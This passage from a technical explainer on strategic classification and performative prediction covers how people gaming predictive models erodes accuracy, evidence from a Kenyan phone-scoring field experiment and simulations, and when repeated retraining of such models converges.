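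*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces the distinction to Hidetoshi Shimodaira. In 2000 he studied maximum likelihood, a fitting method that coincides with ERM under squared loss when the noise is normal with constant variance. An ordinary fit finds the best model for the training population. That model is also best for the new population if the class is correctly specified, but it may be far from the best if the class is misspecified. Simulations in *TILT* (2026), which used linear models and a curve designed to make those models extrapolate badly, are consistent with this. Ordinary ERM did as well as methods built for covariate shift when the two populations were the same, but worse when they differed.

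### When a correct model stays the best one

If the company had also considered curves of the form a + bx + cx², ERM would have found y = x² exactly. With the same cost as before, people would then maximize x′² − 2(x′ − x)², which gives x′ = 2x. They would move much further than they did under the straight line, up to a value of 2, but every forecast would still be correct.

When outcomes are noisy, a correct model's error can change even though it remains the best model. In the bank example, the repayment rate is 0.5 + 0.05x, where x is the balance in thousands of dollars. If savings cause people to repay and everyone saves $2,000 more, the unchanged model's risk falls from 0.197 to 0.147, assuming that the relation also holds above $8,000. The risk falls because the average repayment rate rises from 70% to about 80%, which makes repayment easier to predict. A response that moved people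 towards a repayment rate of 50% would raise the risk, but the model would still be the best available. Kühne and colleagues identify a case in which the risk can't change. If the outcome is a function of its measured causes plus independent noise, a model that contains this function has a squared error equal to the variance of the noise, whatever people do to the causes.

These results assume that the old records can determine the relation wherever people end up. The highest balance in the bank's files was $8,000, and a quarter of the applicants now have more than that. The bank's forecasts for them assume that the same line holds above $8,000, which no old record can confirm. Horowitz and Rosenfeld showed the danger in a simulation. They altered one causal feature in a spam-detection data set so that increasing it improved the outcome within the range of the old data but worsened it beyond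 that range. A method that anticipated how people would move, but assumed their outcomes would stay the same, led some people with good outcomes to move beyond that range, which made their outcomes bad.

Thin data cause a milder version of the same problem. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, calculate how large it is for a correctly specified model fitted to n old records. Apart from a constant and a logarithmic factor, the excess risk on the new population is at most

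Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n.

The matrix I_S⁻¹ measures how imprecisely the old records determine the parameters, and I_T measures how much errors in the parameters affect forecasts for the new population. The trace, Tr, adds up the diagonal entries of their product. For a linear model with d independent features of variance 1, centred at zero in the old data, the expression becomes (‖α‖² + d)/n if everyone's features move by the vector α. With ten features and no movement, this is 10/n. If people raise every feature by three standard deviations, it is (90 + 10)/n = 100/n, and the company needs about ten times as many records for the same accuracy. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method can reduce the error by more than a constant factor.

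Two common remedies have limits here. A company could weight its old records to resemble the new population, which helps when the model class is misspecified. However, the guarantee from Ge and colleagues requires the ratio of new to old frequencies to be bounded, and in the example with practice a quarter of people end up above 1, where there are no records to weight. The company could instead use a much larger class of models. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are often flexible enough to contain something close to the true relation, which makes misspecification less of a concern. But a flexible model also needs records close to where people end up, since its assumptions do little to constrain its predictions between records. Replacing a straight line with a neural network may therefore reduce the error from misspecification but make missing records a bigger problem.

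### What an unmeasured confounder adds

None of the losses described so far required an unmeasured confounder. An unmeasured confounder makes the same losses more common and stops some of the protections from working.

A confounder also creates features that predict the outcome without affecting it. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that can't observe how defensively people drive. Minivan drivers are often parents who worry about their children and drive carefully, so the insurer's model will lead to lower premiums for minivans. Someone who buys a minivan to get a lower premium doesn't become a safer driver. The arithmetic can be the same as in the hiring example, although the feature is now a sign of a hidden cause instead of an effect of the outcome. Let U be careful driving, and suppose Y = C + U and P = U + e₂, with all variances equal to 1. ERM gives C + P/2, with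 an error of 0.5, and if everyone adds 2 to P, the error rises to 1.5.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting trade-off in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. They assume that the hidden variable affects the outcome and the proxies but is independent of the causal features. A model that leaves out the proxies loses what they reveal about the hidden variable, which raises its error by a limited amount, whereas the error of a model that includes them can grow without limit after people respond. In the example, C alone has an error of 1 however people change P, while C + P/2 has an error of 0.5 + s²/4 if everyone adds s to P.

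A confounder can also distort the weight of a true cause, as thrift does in the earlier savings example. Let U now be thrift, so that savings are X = U + e₂ and reliability is Y = X + U + e₁, where U, e₁ and e₂ are independent with variance 1. One more unit of savings raises reliability by 1, but ERM gives savings a weight of 1.5, which includes part of the effect of thrift. The expected squared error is 1.5. If everyone saves 2 more units to please the bank, the forecasts rise by 3 and reliability by only 2, so the error increases to 2.5. If the variables are normally distributed, the model is correctly specified, because the average of Y given X is exactly 1.5X in the records. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's result does not apply here, because savings are no longer independent of the unobserved causes.

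*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the same bias in a simulation of university admissions, in which a student's background affects both their school results and their university grades. Least squares regression found an effect of scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, on university grades, although the simulation included none.

Finally, people's actions can change the hidden variable itself. In another of Shavit and colleagues' examples, holding a motorcycle licence makes a driver slightly safer, because they understand how motorcyclists behave. But learning to ride also makes people more reckless. In the example's units, the licence adds 1 to safety and the recklessness subtracts 2. Even an insurer that knew the licence's exact causal effect, and gave it a weight of 1, would predict that new riders become safer by 1 when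 they actually become less safe by 1. When actions change a hidden cause, the insurer needs to know about that change as well as the correct causal weights for the measured features.

The table lists what happens to the model chosen by ERM in each case. The numbers are expected squared errors from the worked examples.

| Condition | What the response changes | Consequence for the ERM model |
|---|---|---|
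| A feature is an effect of the outcome, and everyone shifts it equally | p(x) and p(y\|x) | Error rises from 0.5 to 1.5; a new intercept brings it back to 0.5 |
| The same, but people shift it unequally, for reasons unrelated to the outcome | p(x) and p(y\|x) | Error rises to 2.5; the best linear refit reaches only 0.83 |
| The same, but people with better outcomes shift it more | p(x) and p(y\|x) | Error rises to 4.5, but a refitted model reaches 0.2 |
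| All features are causes independent of the unobserved causes, and the model class is misspecified | p(x) only | Error rises from 0.0056 to 0.0303, and another model in the class does better |
| The same causes, a correct class, and ample records wherever people end up | p(x) only | The model stays the best one, though its risk may rise or fall |
| The same causes and a correct class, but few or no records where people end up | p(x) only | Forecasts become imprecise, or depend on untested extrapolation |
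| An unmeasured confounder affects a causal feature and the outcome | p(x) and p(y\|x) | The model misjudges the effect of a change; error rises from 1.5 to 2.5 even with a correct class |

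## How much accuracy is lost in measured cases?

Every loss calculated so far depends on an assumption about how much people respond. To measure a real loss, researchers must deploy a fitted model, let people respond, and compare its predictions with outcomes they know from another source. Few field studies do this. Most published figures come from simulations, which combine real records with an assumed response.

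### A field experiment in Kenya

The strongest evidence comes from the experiment cited earlier for its estimates of how hard each phone habit is to change, in which 1,557 Kenyan smartphone users actually changed their behaviour. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports the latest results on accuracy.

The researchers wanted to imitate lenders who score borrowers by their phone use, but financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans. Instead, their app paid people based on a predicted characteristic, such as income, marital status or performance on an intelligence test. For example, it offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week to participants whose phone use looked like that of a high earner. Participants who changed their phone habits for the money were gaming the prediction. The researchers knew most of the true characteristics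 from a survey participants filled in when they joined.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two linear rules, each limited to three phone habits. The standard rule came from LASSO, a form of empirical risk minimization (ERM) with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. The researchers fitted the strategy-robust rule to the behaviour they expected after people responded to it. They also randomized whether participants saw the formula. Those who did could use on-screen sliders to work out what they would earn for, say, ten more calls.

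The table gives the root mean squared error in dollars, which is the typical gap between what the rule paid people and what they were due based on their true characteristic. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Rule and sample | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, everyone | 3.78 (0.09) | 4.64 (0.16) |
| Strategy-robust rule, everyone | 3.71 (0.06) | 4.13 (0.10) |
| Standard rule, only people never paid earlier to change a habit in the rule | 5.12 (0.45) | 4.68 (0.16) |
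| Strategy-robust rule, same restriction | 4.41 (0.27) | 4.11 (0.11) |

In the full sample, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23% and its squared error by about half. An earlier draft of the same paper, by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points for the 23% increase, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The strategy-robust rule, which is of the same kind, avoided about 59% of the increase when people were responding to it instead. That part of the loss was therefore due to the choice of rule.

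The draft also shows the change in ranking expected from the earlier examples. In weeks when nobody had a reason to change their habits, the standard rule would have had an error of $3.66, compared with $3.74 for the strategy-robust rule, but it did worse than the robust rule after people had seen the formula. Hiding the formula protected the standard rule fairly well, as its error of $3.78 was only slightly higher than in the weeks without incentives.

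The last two rows of the table make the 23% less certain. Before the final stage, the researchers had paid many participants to change single habits, so that they could estimate the costs of doing so. When people who had already been paid to change a habit in the rule are excluded, the standard rule's error is $5.12 with the formula hidden and $4.68 with it disclosed, so it does not rise. The difference is less than one standard error of the first figure, so it doesn't show a fall either. Björkegren and colleagues describe the results in this smaller sample as similar to the main ones. This is true of the comparison between the two disclosed rules, where the strategy-robust rule still has the lower error, but not of the increase caused by disclosure.

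The results also differ between characteristics. For income alone, the standard rule's error rose only from $3.55 to $3.68, well within the margin of error. But ten phone habits together explained less than 3% of the variation in income to begin with, so the rule had little accuracy to lose. The income result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a better model.

Real borrowers might respond more or less strongly than the participants did. The weekly payments were similar in size to a typical Kenyan phone loan at the time, but participants could keep the money, which gave them a stronger reason to game the rule than a loan would. Björkegren and colleagues also ran focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each habit and discussed such methods with participants when they joined, to imitate what borrowers would discover over the years. But each offer lasted only a week, so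 participants had little time to practise with a particular formula.

### Other evidence from the field

Car insurance is a second case. Some insurers monitor a customer's driving for a limited period and use the data to set the price. Kühne and colleagues cite a study by Lee and co-authors showing that drivers behave differently during this period and that the change makes the predictions worse. The insurer scores people on their monitored driving, but most of the claims it wants to forecast come later. If some customers drive gently only while the insurer is watching, a good record is less useful for predicting how they will drive for the rest of the year.

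Other studies found that people changed or misreported a feature, but did not measure a model's accuracy. Björkegren and colleagues describe two examples from programmes for the poor. When a census included a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey to look less wealthy. In Colombia, local officials learned the eligibility rule for a programme, and the resulting manipulation was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

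The census study shows that answers about television ownership became less informative. How much accuracy a model would lose depends on how much weight it gives those answers and on who misreports. If rich and poor owners hide their televisions equally often, the answers become noisier, but if mainly rich owners do so, the model will make its errors about the people the programme wants to exclude. The Colombian figure is an amount of money, and converting it into an error rate would require knowing how many decisions changed.

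Average error can also understate the harm from fraud. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a man who studied a phone lender's decisions for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out the rule, and took $30,000 in one day. His applications may have been a tiny share of the lender's cases, so a model's average error could have stayed almost the same despite the loss.

### Simulated responses on real data

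In a simulation, researchers can compare many models on the same people, but they have to decide how those people respond. Horowitz and Rosenfeld ran simulations with two data sets. The first contains 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Because there were so few frauds, they generated more that resembled the real ones and drew balanced samples of 5,500 cases. The second describes 7,076 users of a social network, some of whom were spammers.

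Horowitz and Rosenfeld wanted changes in some features to affect the outcome, but no data set records what a person's outcome would have been with different features. They therefore started with real features, simulated people's responses, and used the output of a function fitted to the data as the true outcome, both before and after the responses. They also hid some of the function's inputs from the models. In the fraud data, the models received six of the 22 inputs directly, along with six proxies computed from some of the others.

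Each simulated person chooses the features that maximize their utility given the model. Moving from rejection to acceptance adds 2 to their utility, and changing their features by a distance d subtracts αd². A rejected person therefore moves to the boundary of the accepted region if it is closer than √(2/α), and otherwise doesn't move. The data contain no information about the true α. Horowitz and Rosenfeld chose it so that about half of the people would move in the first round, which gave α = 1 for fraud and α = 40 for spam. This made the longest worthwhile move about 1.41 for fraud and 0.22 for spam, in the units of the rescaled features.

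The table shows the percentage of cases that each method classified correctly, averaged over 15 random splits of the data. Strategic ERM accounts for how people will change their features but assumes that their outcomes stay the same. The causal method also estimates how outcomes will change.

| Method | Card fraud | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, if nobody responds | 77.5 | 91.2 |
| ERM, after people respond | 66.7 | 75.4 |
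| Repeated retraining | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Strategic ERM | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| Causal method | 86.6 | 92.4 |

The ERM model lost 10.8 percentage points of accuracy on fraud and 15.8 on spam when people responded to it. But these numbers depend largely on the choice of α. Horowitz and Rosenfeld repeated the simulation with other costs. The next table shows how many points of accuracy the ERM model lost each time and what percentage of people moved.

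| Cost of changing features | Fraud: points lost | Fraud: % who moved | Spam: points lost | Spam: % who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the main setting | 16.1 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 27.0 |
| Main setting | 10.8 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Twice the main setting | 6.9 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Four times the main setting | 4.0 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 6.8 |

Even in the main setting, only about a fifth of people moved in response to the ERM model. In response to strategic ERM, 46% moved on fraud and 41% on spam, which is closer to the target of one half.

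Each move also reduced accuracy more, on average, on spam than on fraud. On spam, the points lost almost equal the percentage of people who moved, because the ERM model had rightly rejected nearly all of these people and wrongly accepted them after they moved. On fraud, the loss is only about half the percentage who moved. For roughly 15 of every 20 people who moved, the move turned a correct rejection into an error, while for the other 5 it corrected a wrong rejection. The old model's accuracy therefore affects the loss, since a model that was nearly always right has few wrong rejections for gaming to correct.

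The causal method did better than ERM would have done if nobody had responded, which is possible because the simulated outcomes can improve. On fraud, 11.8% of people went from a bad outcome to a good one under the causal method, compared with 0.4% under ERM. But the average person's gain from the prediction, minus the burden of changing, was −0.48 under the causal method, compared with 0.25 under ERM. On spam, strategic ERM led 7.2% of people from a good outcome to a bad one. This happened because the altered feature described earlier does harm beyond a certain point. The gap between the last two methods therefore shows how much harm such a feature can do, but not how often one occurs.

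A simulation can produce almost any loss of accuracy, depending on its parameters. In one that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show a large effect, the average squared error of an ordinary regression rose from 0.25 to about 4,198 when people responded to it. Such results follow from the assumed responses, and they are only as realistic as the assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their behavior.

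In the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues also used their estimated costs to predict how large the errors would be after disclosure, so their predictions can be compared with the observed errors. For the standard rule, they predicted that the error would rise from $3.66 without any incentive to $7.78. The observed error was $4.64, so it rose by only about a quarter of the predicted amount. For the strategy-robust rule, the prediction of $4.02 was close to the observed $4.13. The simulated response therefore greatly overstated the loss for the rule that was easier to game, even though the costs were measured in the same experiment. One possible reason is that the app never paid more than 1,000 shillings a week, whereas the formula for the response has no upper limit. Simulations with unmeasured costs could be further off, in either direction.

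### Do people choose the best response?

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that assuming people respond exactly optimally leads to implausible predictions when a model uses a cut-off. Rational people with perfect information would produce jumps in the data that real data often don't show.

After the hundred loan applicants in the earlier example responded to a cut-off of 50, 21 of them were at exactly 50 and none were between 30 and 49. If a lender's real data have neither this gap nor this spike, its applicants are not behaving as the model assumes.

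Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisier alternative, in which people have an imperfect idea of the rule and respond to the rule as they perceive it. Suppose a third of the applicants at each score believe that the cut-off is 5 points lower than it is, a third know it exactly, and a third believe that it is 5 points higher. As before, they will raise their scores by up to 20 points, and those with an original score of 50 or more repay. If the true cut-off is c, the groups end up as follows:

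- Those who believe it is c − 5 raise their scores too little, so the lender accepts only people who already had c or more.
- Those who know it get accepted if they started with at least c − 20.
- Those who believe it is c + 5 aim too high, so they get accepted only if they started with at least c − 15.

For cut-offs in the middle of the range, the lender's error in percent is therefore

(|c − 50| + |c − 70| + |c − 65|)/3.

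A cut-off of 50 now misclassifies 11.7% of applicants, compared with 20% under exact best responses. Mistaken beliefs reduce the loss because some defaulters stop short of the cut-off and others don't try. But a cut-off of 70, which produced no errors when everyone best-responded, now misclassifies 8.3%, because some people who would repay raise their scores too little and others wrongly think that acceptance is out of reach. The best cut-off is now 65, with an error of 6.7%. The assumption about behaviour therefore affects the estimated loss, the choice of the best rule, and how much of the loss that rule can remove. With many different beliefs instead of three, the spike at the cut-off would spread into a smooth hump.

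Horowitz and Rosenfeld's simulated people all stop exactly at the boundary, so this criticism applies to their figures too. With noisier responses, the ERM model might lose less accuracy, but methods that rely on predicting where people will stop could also lose some of their advantage.

In Kenya, people behaved clearly differently when they knew the rule. Björkegren and colleagues compared the estimated change in each habit with the direction the rule rewarded. When participants saw the formula, 75.4% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction. When they knew only which characteristic the app was meant to predict, 38.5% did, so most went the other way. For example, people who tried to look like high earners without seeing the formula sent more texts on average, although the rule paid less for each text sent. Few of the individual estimates are statistically significant, but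 the pattern is consistent with people responding to what they believe the rule is.

The formula x′ = x + kθ also predicts the size of the response. In these data, k is one divided by the estimated cost of changing a habit. The disclosed income rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With estimated costs of 0.480 for calls and 0.035 for texts, a typical participant was predicted to make about 1.3 more calls and send about 11 fewer texts in a week. The observed averages were 13.7 more calls and 17.5 fewer texts (standard errors 12.9 and 11.0). Both changes are in the predicted direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether their sizes match the predictions.

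An earlier stage of the experiment better tests the formula's shape. If costs are quadratic, people's response should be proportional to the rate they are offered. Björkegren and colleagues offered people different, randomly chosen rates for the same habit, and sometimes deducted money instead. Average behaviour was approximately linear in the rate, although people seemed to respond less to deductions, for which there were few observations.

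Predicting a rule's error takes more than an accurate average, because people differ in how easily they can change their habits. Those at the 90th percentile of this ability found it about twice as easy as those at the 10th. When Björkegren and colleagues left the unexplained part of these differences out of their calculations, they predicted which disclosed rules would have larger errors no better than if they had assumed that nobody responds. When they included it, they could rank the disclosed rules by error almost as well as they could rank the hidden rules by assuming no response. This agrees with the earlier argument that uneven gaming does more damage than an equal shift by everyone. The test is not fully independent, because the researchers monitored how well their predictions fitted while the experiment was running.

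The experiment can't settle the dispute about jumps, because its payments rose smoothly with the score between a minimum and a maximum, which gave people no reason to cluster at a particular score. The evidence therefore supports the linear formula as a rough description of the average response to a disclosed linear rule. Many lenders and employers use a cut-off instead. To measure the response to a cut-off, researchers would have to compare how scores are distributed around it before and after people learn where it is.

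## When does repeated retraining settle down?

A lender whose model has lost accuracy can refit it on the data that arose under that model. Once the lender deploys the new model, people respond to it as well, and the lender may have to refit again. *Repeated risk minimization* is an idealized form of this process, in which the lender observes the whole induced distribution in every round and finds the best model for it exactly:

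θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).

If θₜ is performatively stable, refitting returns θₜ and the model stops changing. Otherwise, successive models may approach a stable one, swing back and forth, or move further from it with each refit.

### Retraining the fitted line

The straight line fitted to y = x² can do either of two things, depending on how easily people change. In that example, x is how much people practise, y is their later performance, and the original values of x run evenly from 0 to 1. If the company deploys a line with slope θ, everyone practises kθ more, so the values now run from kθ to 1 + kθ. The best line through this part of the curve has the same slope as the curve at the midpoint, which is 2(kθ + 1/2). Each refit therefore changes the slope according to

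θₜ₊₁ = 1 + 2kθₜ.

The intercept changes too, but it doesn't affect how much people practise. The expected squared error is again 1/180 + s²/3 + s⁴, where s is now how far people have moved since the company collected the data for its current line.

| Times retrained | Slope, k = 0.25 | Error after people respond | Slope, k = 1 | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0303 | 1 | 1.34 |
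| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0110 | 3 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.0069 | 7 | 261 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.0059 | 15 | 4,117 |
| Limit | 2 | 0.0056 | none | none |

With k = 0.25, each round of retraining halves the gap between the line's slope and 2. At the limit, people practise 0.5 more than they originally did, and the line is the best one for them, so the error is back at 1/180.

With k = 1, a steeper line makes people practise more, and the extra practice moves them to a steeper part of the curve. A slope of −1 would reproduce itself, since 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, but it would require negative amounts of practice, and retraining from any other slope doubles the distance from −1 each round. Retraining stops settling down at k = 0.5, where the slope rises by exactly 1 per round and no slope reproduces itself.

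### Why retraining converges when the response is weak

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough relative to the curvature of the loss. Their theorem uses three constants:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex. As a function of the parameters, it curves upward at least as fast as the parabola (γ/2)‖θ‖², for every data point.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its gradient with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or in the data point.
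- The distribution map has sensitivity ε, meaning that W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the members of one population to turn it into the other. If everyone games a linear score by adding kθ to their features, ε is at most k.

Let G(θ) be the model the lender gets by refitting on D(θ). For any two models θ and θ′, let φ = G(θ) and φ′ = G(θ′) be their refits. Each refit minimises the risk on the data it was fitted to. If neither minimum is at the edge of the allowed parameters, the gradient of Risk(·, D(θ)) is zero at φ and the gradient of Risk(·, D(θ′)) is zero at φ′. The full proof also covers minima at the edge.

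The proof bounds one quantity from both sides, namely the size of the gradient of Risk(·, D(θ′)) at φ. This gradient is zero at φ′, and strong convexity makes it grow with distance, so at φ it is at least γ‖φ − φ′‖. On the other hand, the gradient at φ would be zero if the data came from D(θ). Replacing D(θ) with D(θ′) changes it by at most β times the distance between the two populations, which is at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. Together, the bounds give

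‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If the factor ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, refitting brings any two models closer together, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one stable model. With that model as θ′, each round multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. Reducing the distance to 1% of its starting value takes at most 7 rounds if ρ is 0.5, 44 if it is 0.9 and 459 if it is 0.99.

The fitted line does not quite meet these conditions. The squared loss for a single person is the same for all combinations of slope and intercept that give that person the same forecast, so it isn't strongly convex for every data point. Lee and Zrnic (2026) point out in *Partially Performative Prediction* that it is enough for the expected loss to be strongly convex. For the line, the formula for the slope also gives the factor directly, as 2k.

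### How retraining fails without these conditions

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. To see why curvature matters, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is y = εθ. If the deployed θ is 0.1, the outcome is positive, so the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the next outcome negative, so refitting returns 1, and it then keeps alternating between −1 and 1. This happens however small ε is, because a straight-line loss has its minimum at one end of the range. Adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² makes the loss curved. As long as the minimum stays inside the range, refitting then returns −(ε/γ)θ, which shrinks towards zero if ε is below γ.

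A loss with a sharp kink can cause a similar swing. In the counterexample showing why smoothness is needed, retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε), so a weaker response (a smaller ε) makes the swing wider.

Without the sensitivity condition, retraining may never settle, for example when the response jumps at a threshold. Suppose a school forecasts a pupil's probability of dropping out, θ, and helps the pupil if θ is at least 1/2. The pupil drops out exactly when the school gives no help. After a forecast of 1, the school helps and the pupil stays, so refitting on the outcome returns 0. The school then gives no help, the pupil drops out, and refitting returns 1. The forecasts keep alternating between 1 and 0, each with the maximum squared loss of 1, and no stable forecast exists. A constant forecast of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4.

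Real cases are less extreme, but such jumps do occur. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites a study of Wisconsin public schools, where pupils who score below a cutoff receive help and the likelihood of graduating changes abruptly at that cutoff.

Retraining can also fail to settle when the response is smooth but too strong. Suppose the outcome is 1 + εθ, where θ is the forecast, and the loss is (y − θ)². Then β equals γ, so ρ equals ε, and each refit changes the forecast from θ to 1 + εθ. The forecasts converge to 1/(1 − ε) if ε is below 1 and grow without limit if ε is 1 or more. The theorem's threshold therefore cannot be raised in general.

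### Strong responses that do no harm, and some that do

The threshold is for the worst case, so retraining can settle well beyond it. If everyone games a linear rule by the same amount, as in the hiring example, one refit corrects the intercept and later refits change nothing, however large k is.

Uneven gaming is more troublesome. Suppose an employer forecasts skill from a test score with a variance of 1, and the slope in the old records is also 1. Each applicant raises their score by kγθ, where γ is now their personal gaming ability, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. If γ has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to skill and to the original score, gaming adds k²θ² to the variance of the scores without changing their covariance with skill. Refitting therefore gives

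θₜ₊₁ = 1/(1 + k²θₜ²).

With k = 1, the slope settles at about 0.68. With k = 3, it goes from 1 to 0.10, then 0.92, then 0.12, and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. A large weight on the test causes so much uneven gaming that the scores become unreliable, so the employer cuts the weight. People then have little reason to game the test, so the scores become informative again and the employer restores the weight. This cycle appears when k exceeds 2.

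Cut-offs show a third pattern, in which retraining settles even though another cut-off would make fewer errors. Among the hundred loan applicants, the best cut-off after people had responded to 50 was 51. If the lender deploys 51, the 19 defaulters with original scores from 31 to 49 move up to 51, and the best cut-off becomes 52. The cut-off keeps rising by one point per round. Each time, one fewer defaulter can reach it, and one more person who repays ends up exactly at it. At 60, the group at the cut-off has 10 defaulters and 11 people who repay, so rejecting them all would be worse than accepting them. Retraining stops there after ten rounds, with an error of 10%, although a cut-off of 70 would make no errors. If the lender recorded scores in tenths of a point, reaching 60 would take a hundred rounds.

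### A simulation of credit scoring

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theorem on 18,357 records from a public data set of borrowers. Each record had ten features, and 45% of the records were defaults. Simulated applicants could change three features: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. The applicants gamed the lender's logistic regression according to the best-response formula from the bank example, with ε in place of k.

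Retraining converged when ε was small but not when it was large. In a version with only two features, both of which people could game, retraining with a small ε led to a stable model close to the performatively optimal one. With a large ε, the models oscillated.

The theorem's condition is strict here. The lender's penalty on large weights gives γ = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so ε has to be below roughly 0.027. Only one of the ε values the researchers tested, 0.01, met this condition. They also ran a version in which the lender takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting completely. None of the values met the condition for that version, but it still converged for the smaller ones. A lender's models may therefore settle even when the theorem's condition isn't met. But as in the simulations described earlier, the researchers chose the strength of the response.

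### Limited data and smaller updates

Real lenders refit their models on samples, and sampling error keeps moving the refitted model even when it is near the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues show that with enough data in each round, the models get within a chosen distance of the stable model and stay there, provided ε is below γ/(2β). But the amount of data their guarantee requires grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten features and one outcome, halving the distance requires about 2¹¹, or 2,048, times as many records per round. This requirement comes from their proof, and other methods can work with far less data.

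A gradient step moves the model only part of the way to the refitted one. The original proof that this method settles down assumed an even weaker response than the proof for full retraining did. With very small steps, ε had to be below γ/(β + γ) instead of γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues left open whether the method needed this stricter condition. Lee and Zrnic later showed that it doesn't, because with a suitable step size the method settles down for every ε below γ/β.

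Smaller steps can stop an oscillation. If the employer with k = 3 moves its slope only halfway to the refitted value each time, the slope goes from 1 to 0.55, then to 0.41, and settles at about 0.40. But smaller steps only slow a runaway process. In the fitted-line example with k = 1, moving halfway gives θₜ₊₁ = 0.5 + 1.5θₜ, which still grows without limit.

### Finding a stable model when the response is strong

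If retraining fails, another method might still find a stable model. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete once ρ is slightly above 1, so no method is likely to do it quickly in every case.

PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution must exist but may be very hard to find. A typical example is finding a dead end in a huge maze of one-way corridors, where every room has at most one way in and one way out. Anyone who starts in a room with no way in must eventually reach a dead end, but the path can be exponentially long compared with the description of the maze. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast method for it would give a fast method for all the others. Finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone,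 is also PPAD-complete. Nobody has proved that fast methods are impossible, but researchers have searched for decades without finding one.

In the hard cases, the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters. Without limits on the parameters, finding a stable model would only mean solving a system of linear equations. The problem is hard because each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1, so the solver must also work out which parameters end up at a limit. The more accurate the answer has to be, the closer to 1 the value of ρ at which hard cases begin. For an error of at most 0.001, as Anagnostides and colleagues measure it, hard cases exist with ρ no higher than about 1.07.

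They also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. If an institution can learn how people respond only by proposing a model and seeing what refitting would return, the number of trials it needs to find a stable model grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case, however it chooses the trials.

These results concern the hardest possible distribution maps, which may be very different from how borrowers respond. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether finding a stable model is as hard in standard strategic classification, where people respond to a classifier at a fixed cost, but they suspect it may be easier. They prove that it is hard in an extension where the institution can also influence the costs, for example through audits and penalties.

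### Randomizing over past models

Both the hardness result and the alternating forecasts concern a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the institution choose at random among several models. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture induces. In symbols, for a mixture μ and every alternative θ′,

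E[Risk(θ, D(θ))] ≤ E[Risk(θ′, D(θ))], with θ drawn from μ.

Their method changes retraining in two ways. The institution refits on all the data it has collected, instead of only the latest. At the end, it draws at random from all the models it has deployed, with equal probability.

The proof uses *regret*, a concept from online learning that means the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Over T rounds, each model faces data from its own induced distribution, so the average loss is, in expectation, the loss of the equal mixture. Regret divided by T measures how much a single alternative could improve on that mixture. Many standard algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than T even if an opponent picks the data after seeing the model. The argument therefore needs no assumption about how people respond, not even that their response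 changes continuously with the model.

The school example shows this effect. If the school starts with a forecast of 1 and then always forecasts the average of all past outcomes, it predicts 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. The forecasts approach 1/2 and the loss approaches 1/4. The mixture of these forecasts is almost stable because half of them are exactly 1/2 and lead to help, while nearly all the others are just below 1/2 and don't. Half of all pupils therefore drop out, which makes 1/2 the best single forecast for the whole group. A permanent forecast of 1/2 would not be stable, because every pupil would get help and stay in school, and refitting would then give a forecast of 0.

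For a γ-strongly convex loss, the possible improvement after T rounds of this kind of retraining is at most G²(log T + 1)/(2γT) in expectation, where G is the largest gradient norm. Mixtures produced by gradient descent have a similar guarantee for any convex loss, but the bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√T.

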